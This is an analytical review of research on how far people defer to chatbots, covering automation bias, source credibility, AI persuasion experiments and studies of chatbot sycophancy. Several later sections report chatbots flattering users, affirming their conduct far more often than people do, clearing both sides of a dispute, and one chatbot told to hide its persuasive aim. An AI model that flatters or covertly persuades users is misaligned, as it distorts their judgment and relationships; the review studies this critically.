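Psychologists and communication researchers were studying trust in machines long before chatbots became popular. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and less biased than people. In his account, a sign that a machine is at work brings the rule to mind, and people then apply it without assessing the particular machine. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested this in 2019 with a mock airline booking. People were more willing to give their card details to a machine agent than to a human one. The more strongly they already believed in the rule, the more willing they were to give the machine their details, but this belief made no difference with the human agent.

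In 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, Shivani Kapania and colleagues reported more deference to AI among internet users in India. Many of the people they interviewed and surveyed accepted AI decisions without evidence that the system was any good, and some blamed themselves when it failed. Kapania's team called this "AI authority" and pointed out that most earlier research came from places where people were more sceptical. The recent American polls don't show deference this strong. Attitudes to AI evidently vary between countries, and they may have changed in India since 2022.

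*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes the heuristic as a tendency to regard automation as precise, objective, rule-bound and superior at computation. Not all of these qualities are relevant to a quarrel. Deciding whether a woman was right to hang up on her sister, for example, involves no computation. If the heuristic affects her at all, it is probably because she presumes that a machine is impartial.

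### What the interface adds

The way a chatbot presents its answers may make them seem authoritative, whatever the user believes about machines. A chatbot merges its sources, so the user doesn't see them disagree, as she might in search results that list an advice column next to an angry forum thread. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that AI systems can combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, which makes it easier for users to accept answers uncritically.

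Many chatbots also display something that looks like deliberation. Before answering, a reasoning model generates intermediate text, called its chain of thought, which tends to improve the answer. The user may see that text, a summary of it, or just a label such as "analysing". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this display can encourage unwarranted deference in two steps. First, wording such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" makes the system seem capable of judgement. Second, this impression allows the belief that machines are cleverer and more objective than people to take hold. The second step is needed because people don't defer to everyone who can think. The displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer, so users can trust them more than they should.

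The paper reports no experiment of its own and bases its argument on other people's studies, several of them in medicine. In one, some clinicians saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, an explanation could raise trust even when its content was random. In a third, on skin diagnoses, explanations written by a language model led laypeople to follow the AI more uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. The paper also cites a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone checking a museum's opening hours has little reason to click whether or not she trusts Google.

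None of this isolates the effect of visible reasoning on a person who asks for a verdict about her own life. Seeing the reasoning could even make a careful reader trust the verdict less, if the steps include "I have only heard one side".

### Automation bias

The oldest evidence on what people do, rather than what they say, comes from aviation. Automation bias means following an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts that output. It can lead a pilot to miss a failing engine because the system gave no warning (an error of omission), or to follow the system's prompt to shut down a healthy engine even though the gauges read normal (an error of commission).

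In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer's help. All participants had instruments that were always right. Some also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and that was very reliable but not perfect. The participants with the computer did worse at monitoring. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted both their training and the instruments.

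In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and linked automation bias to complacency, in which people monitor an aid less closely because they trust it. They argued that attention was central to both, and concluded that both experts and novices were susceptible. Skitka and colleagues found in an experiment that people held responsible for accuracy made fewer errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

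| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was misleading. But reading each row of the table as a before-and-after comparison overstates the harm, because correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column. The table also has no row for radiologists who received the same suggestions from a senior colleague. The experiment therefore shows that people follow advice they attribute to a machine, but not whether they would have followed the same advice from a person as much.

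### When people prefer the machine, and when they don't

Two well-known findings about algorithms seem to contradict each other. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported algorithm aversion. Their participants chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts, such as how well business students would do, or to a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and err, were less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed the human. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported algorithm appreciation. People who estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, or forecast a song's chart position, moved further towards the same numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people.

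Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Dietvorst's had. In Logg's experiments, the preference for the algorithm also weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, and professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in 2019 that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a date, than for tasks that seem objective, such as analysing data. When people came to see a task as more objective, their trust in algorithms for it rose.

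So appreciation is most likely on numerical tasks where the algorithm has not visibly failed, and aversion is most likely after a visible failure or on matters of taste and feeling. The woman's quarrel with her sister has features of both cases. It is highly subjective, which should make her wary of a machine's opinion, but she will never see the chatbot make an obvious mistake about it, because no later result will prove the verdict wrong. She may therefore keep trusting the chatbot for years after it misjudges her sister, though she might lose trust in it by April if it got her tax wrong.

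These studies used statistical models that output numbers. A chatbot writes warm, fluent prose, and people may not think of it as an algorithm.

### What people do with a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps thinking about the rest. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

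In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time.

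That last figure overstates how credulous people were, because many would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer on their own. People without the chatbot were wrong 54 per cent of the time. Having the faulty chatbot available raised the error rate by 14 percentage points, and participants consulted it on about 53 per cent of those puzzles. If it had no effect on the puzzles where participants didn't open it, then roughly 27 in every 100 consultations turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is still a lot given that using it was optional.

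Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent. Even so, the paid group solved 45.5 per cent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent of those they did without it.

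Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, as the perception version of the authority claim predicts. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have raised their trust in it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limitation in another study, in which crediting an AI system with knowledge or intelligence was correlated with taking its advice but not shown to cause it.

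The puzzles required an answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to give one in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these details wrong. Stronger models often got them right, so the results show how people respond to bad answers, not how often chatbots give them.

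In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it. Where no money was at stake, access to the chatbot cut correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent, so people must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right.

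In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants' average rating was 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it. Low confidence when people declined to answer can explain only a small part of this difference. People without the chatbot declined 17 per cent of the time, and even if they had rated their confidence at zero every time they declined, their average confidence in the answers they gave would have been only about 36.

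Small payments for accuracy, with equal fines for mistakes, made people consult the chatbot less and override it more. In the experiment where people were reminded of the payments before each question, those with the chatbot declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those without it. Money and the chatbot had largely independent effects on people's willingness to say "I don't know", although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would weaken the effect of money.

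They contrast this deference with older research on advice, in which people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. The comparison is not quite fair, because people in those studies usually had their own estimate to defend, whereas someone with no idea what colour the turtle was has nothing to weigh against the chatbot's answer.

A chatbot's errors can mislead even professionals trained in AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. AI-Rx,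 a healthcare newsletter, reports that the group with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with faulty advice scored 14 points lower on that measure and 18.3 points lower on the accuracy of its leading diagnosis.

AI-Rx attributes the 14-point drop to using AI, but both groups had ChatGPT. The drop is the difference between the group that got good advice and the group that got bad advice. Without a third group that worked unaided, we can't tell how much of that difference is harm. Its size is also uncertain because the study had only 44 physicians.

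### Does agreement work the same way?

In all these trials, a machine suggests an answer to a question that has a correct one. The radiologist can look at the mammogram again, and the film buff can find the scene. When a chatbot tells the woman that she was right to hang up, it only repeats what she already thought, and she has nowhere to look up whether she was right.

The results on commission errors therefore apply poorly to the woman's case. People make such errors when they follow a machine's output over conflicting evidence. She faces no such conflict if she already believed she was right, so an 80 per cent rate of following wrong advice does not estimate how far agreement will sway her. The puzzles come closest to her situation, because the chatbot's wrong answer was often the participant's own first thought, and it must have confirmed a mistake that some participants were about to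 make. Shaw and Nave did not record first answers, so their results do not separate these participants from those who changed their minds to agree with the chatbot.

Omission errors are a better match. A pilot stops scanning the gauges when the warning system is silent, and the woman may likewise stop looking for what she has missed when the chatbot tells her "you were right." She doesn't ask her father how the call sounded from the next room. A sycophantic chatbot encourages this omission by leaving out the objection that would have prompted her to check.

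Agreement also gives people less reason to check the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that advice which conflicts with a person's own view should normally lower her confidence, so it is odd that their participants became more confident. When the advice agrees with her, there is no conflict to make her reconsider. The experienced radiologists probably resisted wrong suggestions because they could see the conflict with the image. The woman knows far more about her sister than the chatbot does, but that knowledge protects her only if something prompts her to use it to question a verdict she likes.

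This is probably worse when answers are hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. To check the verdict on the quarrel, she would have to phone her sister, which is what she is trying to decide whether to do. But the medical findings concern answers that someone could verify with enough effort, and it is a guess that people also defer more on questions that no fact would settle.

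The remedies from the puzzle experiment are the findings that apply least to the woman's quarrel with her sister. Payments and prompt feedback made people in the experiment more critical of the chatbot, but nobody pays the woman to judge the quarrel accurately, and she may prefer a comfortable answer to a correct one. If she gets any feedback, it will be a less friendly Christmas, which she can blame on her sister.

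The rise in confidence is the finding most relevant to agreement, because agreeing with someone who already holds a belief can only change how confident they are in it. But in these trials, people had often just learned the answers they became more confident in from the chatbot. An experiment on agreement would have to record what people believed beforehand, then have the chatbot agree with it.

Showing that people treat chatbots as authorities would require comparing chatbots with human advisers. Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, compared people who had a chatbot with people who had no help, and the physician trial compared good chatbot advice with bad. A friend who confidently gave the same wrong answers might have misled just as many people. Marcoccia and colleagues say that their results could reflect trust in AI, the lower effort of accepting a ready-made answer, or a tendency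 to doubt fluent text less. Only trust in AI is a form of authority, and a fluent friend could produce the other two effects.

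## How much does the source of a message change its effect?

By the early 1950s, psychologists were attributing identical messages to different sources to see how much the source changed a message's effect. In recent years, several teams have repeated these experiments with "AI" as one of the sources.

*Human or machine?* summarises the standard account, which divides a source's credibility into expertise, the ability to give correct information, and trustworthiness, the motivation to be objective. Credibility depends on the audience's impression of both. The woman's best friend may understand families very well and still lack credibility on this quarrel, because she knows he is on her side.

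### Oppenheimer and Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students booklets of four articles on topics of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. For the submarine article, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others saw that of Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94 per cent of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1 per cent had said so of Pravda.

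The students gave their opinions in that survey, right after reading, and again four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions, for a total of 244 readings. Each figure below is the share of readings after which students moved towards the article's position, minus the share after which they moved away from it.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
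| Straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Change over the next four weeks | −10.7 | +7.4 |
| After four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |

The trusted names had more than three times the immediate effect, but a month later that advantage had disappeared. Students learned as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, so those who distrusted Pravda had evidently read the article but not accepted it. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the distrusted sources' influence later rose because people remember an argument after they have stopped connecting it with whoever made it. Other researchers had trouble reproducing that rise, and found it mostly when readers learned the source only after reading, as these students did. Even if the chatbot's authority faded in the same way, that would not help the woman much, because she will decide this week whether to phone her sister.

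The experiment had no neutral source, and Hovland and Weiss attribute the gap mainly to students rejecting the distrusted names. If so, the 16 points mostly reflect distrust of sources like Pravda, and Oppenheimer's name may have added little. The claim that authority multiplies harm holds only if people give a chatbot's message more weight than the same message from a friend, or from a stranger they don't regard as a propagandist.

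In 2004 Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of this research. Highly credible sources generally persuaded people more than less credible ones did, but under some conditions they persuaded people less. This can happen when people already agree with the message, which makes it relevant to validation. In 1978 Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt found that people who already favoured a proposal supported it more after hearing a moderately credible source argue for it than after hearing a highly credible one. They proposed that supporters think up their own arguments when they doubt the advocate, but don't bother when the advocate seems able to make the case.

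### When credibility should matter most

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, is the best-known attempt to predict when a message's source matters. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message's arguments. People with both the motivation and the ability to elaborate judge the message by its arguments (the central route), while those who lack either rely more on cues such as the speaker's credentials (the peripheral route).

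In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final-year exam, either the following year or in ten years' time. The students then heard a strong or weak case for the exam, which came from either a school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated long before it began responded mainly to the source.

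Taken at face value, the model predicts that a chatbot's authority will matter little to someone asking about her own life. Few things matter more to the woman than her sister and her father, so she should weigh the reasons she gets and care less about their source. Perceived authority would then be more dangerous for idle questions than for serious ones.

But the prediction applies only when there are arguments to weigh, and a bare "You did what's right for you" contains none. Even people who are involved in an issue can be influenced by the source when the arguments are ambiguous. In a 1994 experiment by Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran, people read about a new answering machine. When the evidence was mixed, the source's credibility swayed even those who believed their opinion would count, because it affected how they interpreted the evidence. In a family quarrel, the evidence is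 nearly always mixed. People may also treat the source as a reason in its own right, since a careful person who can't check a verdict has good cause to ask who gave it.

### The same words under an AI label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" wrote the text, told others that a human "policy expert" wrote it, and named no author to the rest. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

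Other teams have used live conversations. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o, introduced as either an AI or "an expert", then argued against the belief for two rounds. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) did much the same with 554 people and COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but their human label was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and they added typing delays and spelling mistakes to make it believable. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, with or without a prominent banner identifying it as AI.

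| Study | AI label compared with | Average shift, in points out of 100 | Difference made by the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human policy expert | 9.7 | −1.0 (−2.9 to 0.8) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | 9.7 | 0.1 (−1.7 to 2.0) |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | No label | 12.6 without a label | 0.1 (−2.0 to 2.1, a 90% interval) |
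| Boissin and colleagues | "An expert" | 10 for conspiracies, 5 for other beliefs | Not significant |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | 7.1 with the AI label | −5.9 (−9.2 to −2.6) |

None of these results supports the source version of the authority claim. The comparison between the two experts is the most useful because its interval is narrow. At the upper end, the AI label adds 0.8 points to a shift of about 10, an increase of 8 per cent, which is far less than a doubling. At the lower end, it removes almost a third of the shift. Among participants who believed the label, the estimated gap was wider, with the AI label producing a shift 1.8 points smaller than the human expert label did (interval from 3.7 points smaller to 0.1 larger). However, both labels claimed expertise, so the comparison doesn't test an ordinary chatbot against an ordinary acquaintance.

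The null result from Boissin and colleagues is weaker than it looks. They report that the data favour a model without any label effect by a factor of about 518,000. That figure compares a simple model with one that has six extra terms, covering the label, the chatbot's tone and their interactions, so it is evidence against the six terms together and tells us little about whether the label alone has a small effect. The word "expert" was also a weak manipulation. In their closing comments, 45 per cent of the people given that label clearly took their partner for a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

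The British banner told participants little they didn't already know. In every group, including the one without a banner, 98 or 99 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that such banners don't weaken persuasion, but it can't show what would have happened if people had believed a human was typing.

Confidence in the conspiracy fell nearly twice as far under the human label as under the AI label. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people feel less judged by a machine and, following the machine heuristic, expect it to be less biased. But participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the supposed AI, by about half a standard deviation, although the same model had written for both.

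Some of that advantage may come from how they selected the sample. They dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was really human, about a third of everyone given the human label, but had no reason to make a similar cut in the AI group. If the doubters' beliefs had fallen only as far as the AI group's did, including them would shrink the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. If their beliefs had not fallen at all, the gap would be under 2.

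It is unclear why this study found a difference when the other conspiracy study didn't. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots, and that they pay more attention to the source when a topic affects them personally, as their health does. The second suggestion conflicts with the elaboration likelihood model. If it is right, the source may matter a good deal when someone is quarrelling with a sister, but a friend's agreement would have more effect than a chatbot's.

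Many more studies have asked people what they think of a labelled text without checking whether it changed their minds. In a 2026 meta-analysis of 31 such studies, Kim, Lee and Park found that news readers rated articles labelled as AI-written, and their sources, as slightly less credible. The difference was larger when a human had actually written the article. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. Such ratings are a poor guide to influence. People who read an "expert AI" message in the policy experiment could have rated the writing poorly and still supported the policy afterwards.

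### What chatbots persuade with

If the label has so little effect, something else must be persuading people, and the best evidence points to the quantity of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about 707 political issues. They told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's morals or presenting facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point.

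The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Differences in that count explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. The claims didn't have to be right. One version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to use facts, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate then, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. False claims did not persuade better than true ones, though. When the researchers told a model to make things up, its accuracy fell and its persuasiveness did not significantly change.

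Research on conspiracy theories supports the same conclusion. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short conversations with a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracies they had named themselves. Participants had been told that the AI was neutral, so they may have been deferring to it. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard conversation and by 11.9 when they presented it as a debate. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

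Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated beforehand how far they trusted AI. The conversation moved people 2.1 points further for each step up the seven-point trust scale (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 3.2). The researchers call this difference modest because people with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. But if the slope held across the whole scale, the most trusting people would move about 13 points further than the least trusting, which matches the conversation's average effect in the researchers' latest experiment. The experiments did not assign trust at random, so the difference may reflect some other trait, such as openness to new ideas.

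### Damaging a chatbot's credibility

Experiments that attack a chatbot's reputation give better support to the perception version of the claim, that agreement counts for more from an adviser who seems more objective. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (95 per cent interval 16 to 40). Because the warnings were assigned at random, this is firmer evidence than any correlation between trust and persuasion.

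In the British policy experiment, a third group saw the banner along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive purpose. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as other participants' did. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. The two findings are compatible, because the conspiracy study's estimate was just imprecise enough to allow for a halving of the effect, and learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its aims gives people more reason to distrust it than learning that it will argue.

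People respond to what they believe about a chatbot's motives, even though simply knowing that it is a chatbot has little effect on them. All these manipulations lowered trust. Like the Yale experiment, they show that people discount a source they suspect, but not that raising a chatbot's perceived objectivity above its usual level would increase its influence.

### Why agreement may work differently

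In almost all of these experiments, the message pushed people towards a view they did not hold or held weakly, and many of them resisted. The Americans whom the researchers had warned about bias wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest in the conversation. In the British experiment, the less a person supported the policy at the start, the more they reported arguing with the chatbot in their heads. A source's credibility seems to matter partly because it affects how hard people resist.

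When a chatbot agrees with a user, she has no opposing view to resist, and people examine welcome news less closely. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they were at risk of disease. Those who believed they were at risk took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

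It isn't clear whether the source matters more or less when people don't scrutinize a message. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who don't examine the arguments rely on cues, so an impressive source should persuade them more. But someone who hears what she already believes may accept it from anybody. The Yale data offer some support for the idea that the source matters more. Students judged whether each article's conclusion was justified, and Hovland and Weiss reported the answers separately for those who had already agreed with the conclusion.

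| | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already agreed | 71.7% | 51.2% | 20.5 |
| Disagreed or didn't know | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3 |

The name at the foot of the page mattered at least as much to students who already agreed with what they were reading. But with only about 45 readings in each cell of the top row, the difference between 20.5 and 13.3 could easily be chance, and students can judge a conclusion justified without becoming surer of it. In the 1978 experiment, by contrast, supporters responded better to the less credible source.

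The messages also differ in content. The persuasive chatbots supplied facts, while validation often contains none. Facts can persuade people whoever presents them, which leaves little for a source label to add. The closest comparison to validation is the conspiracy chatbot that had to argue without evidence, which still lowered belief by 3.8 points. Costello and colleagues did not vary who people in that condition thought was speaking, so nobody knows how much of the remaining effect depended on the source.

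Even if people reasoned perfectly, finding that the source doesn't change the effect of disagreement would not show that the same is true of agreement, because flattery weakens only agreement as evidence. Suppose the woman believes that her friend flatters her half the time and the chatbot never does, and that both otherwise judge as well as the chatbot in the earlier calculation. Disagreement then has a likelihood ratio of 9 from either source, while agreement has a ratio of 9 from the chatbot and only 1.7 from the friend.

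| Her belief that she was right, starting from 80% | Friend | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing that she was wrong | 31% | 31% |
| After hearing that she was right | 87% | 97% |

A researcher running a persuasion experiment would measure only the upper row and conclude that the source makes no difference. If the user instead thinks of chatbots as flatterers and of her friend as blunt, the friend's agreement would count for more, and the upper row would still show no difference.

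The effect in the lower row is also harder to measure. Someone who is already 80 per cent sure of a claim can become up to 80 points less sure but at most 20 points more sure. In the political conversations, people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. An experiment on agreement therefore has to detect a difference between two small shifts, and a sample large enough to study persuasion may be too small for that.

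## Does a chatbot's agreement count for more than a person's?

Several teams have compared chatbots with people directly, by counting how often each agrees or by measuring how much each influences someone. Chatbots agree more often than strangers do. But no comparison so far shows that the same agreement has more influence when it comes from a chatbot, and none tested agreement from a participant's real friend.

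### How often chatbots and people agree

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had found the poster at fault, and 6,560 statements describing harmful conduct, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document. The models had to give a one-word verdict on each forum post. Another language model marked whether each reply to the other two sets approved of the user's conduct, disapproved of it or did neither.

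The paper's headline is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the 49 is in percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that people approved 39 per cent of the time on the requests for advice. The models approved between 77 and 94 per cent of the time, with an average of 87, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A rate 49 per cent higher than people's would have been only 58 per cent. The headline figure looks like an average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47), although the third set had no human answers to compare with.

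The models cleared 51 per cent of the posters whom the forum had condemned. The human figure for these posts is zero only because the researchers picked posts whose top comment condemned the poster. Individual readers would have cleared some of them. The 51 per cent therefore measures how often models depart from the forum's verdict, and it overstates how far they differ from a typical person. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion also holds when they use the judgements of paid online workers as the baseline.

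The 39 and 87 per cent figures exclude the about seven in ten replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. Readers can add these replies back using the counts in the earlier version.

| Reply to a request for advice | People | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly approves | 12% | 25% |
| Clearly disapproves | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 68% | 72% |

When someone asked for advice, the models approved about twice as often as people did. About one human answer in five contained clear criticism, compared with about one model answer in thirty. Much of the gap between chatbots and people therefore comes from chatbots criticizing less often.

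All but 39 of the 3,027 human answers came from Reddit, and the researchers used the answer that readers had rated best. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that Reddit users are expected to be argumentative, so almost any polite adviser would look sycophantic by comparison.

The models in the count date from 2025 or earlier. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested newer ones, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested each model through both the programming interface that researchers normally use and the website that the public uses. Social sycophancy was generally more common on the websites, with odds up to 7.6 times as high, so studies that use the programming interface may understate how much of it ordinary users see.

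Klem and Peters also ran a test that needs no human baseline. They gave each model one party's account of a dispute, then the other's, and counted how often the model cleared both. DeepSeek's model did so in 82 per cent of disputes through the programming interface and 43 per cent on its website, the reverse of the general pattern. If the woman and her sister each described their quarrel to a chatbot like this, there is a good chance it would tell both that they had done nothing wrong.

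### What agreement did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 Americans in total, on how agreement affects the person who receives it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. In one dispute, a man at a family Christmas tells his parents that his wife is pregnant, and the news reaches the host, his brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The forum's consensus was that he was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had answered that he was not, and the researchers used that answer as the agreeing reply. For the disagreeing reply, they had GPT-4o present the forum's arguments in its own style.

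After reading one of the two replies, participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much agreement changed the ratings, compared with disagreement, on scales from 1 to 7.

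| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right (95% interval) | Willingness to make amends (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" label | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

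These are large effects for a single reply or a short conversation. They also appeared in people's messages to the other person. Half of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disagreement. Whether the wording was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to either rating. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about those conflicts than any reply contained.

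Participants also preferred the agreeing replies that affected them this way, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In both the wording experiment and the live chat, they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

All three experiments compare agreement with condemnation. In the live chat, the researchers told the disagreeing chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Criticism must account for some of the difference, and possibly most of it, by making people humbler. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. The flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a three-week study in the same paper,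 people with a flattering chatbot felt no more certain of their views than people with a neutral one.

The results don't contradict each other, because Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different from blame and certainty. But the results suggest that the missing criticism may cause more of the harm than the agreement itself.

### The same reply from a person or an AI

The second experiment in the table most directly tests the source version of the authority claim. Everyone read replies that an AI system had written, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written theirs. Agreement influenced both groups, and the label did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, either by itself or in combination with agreement.

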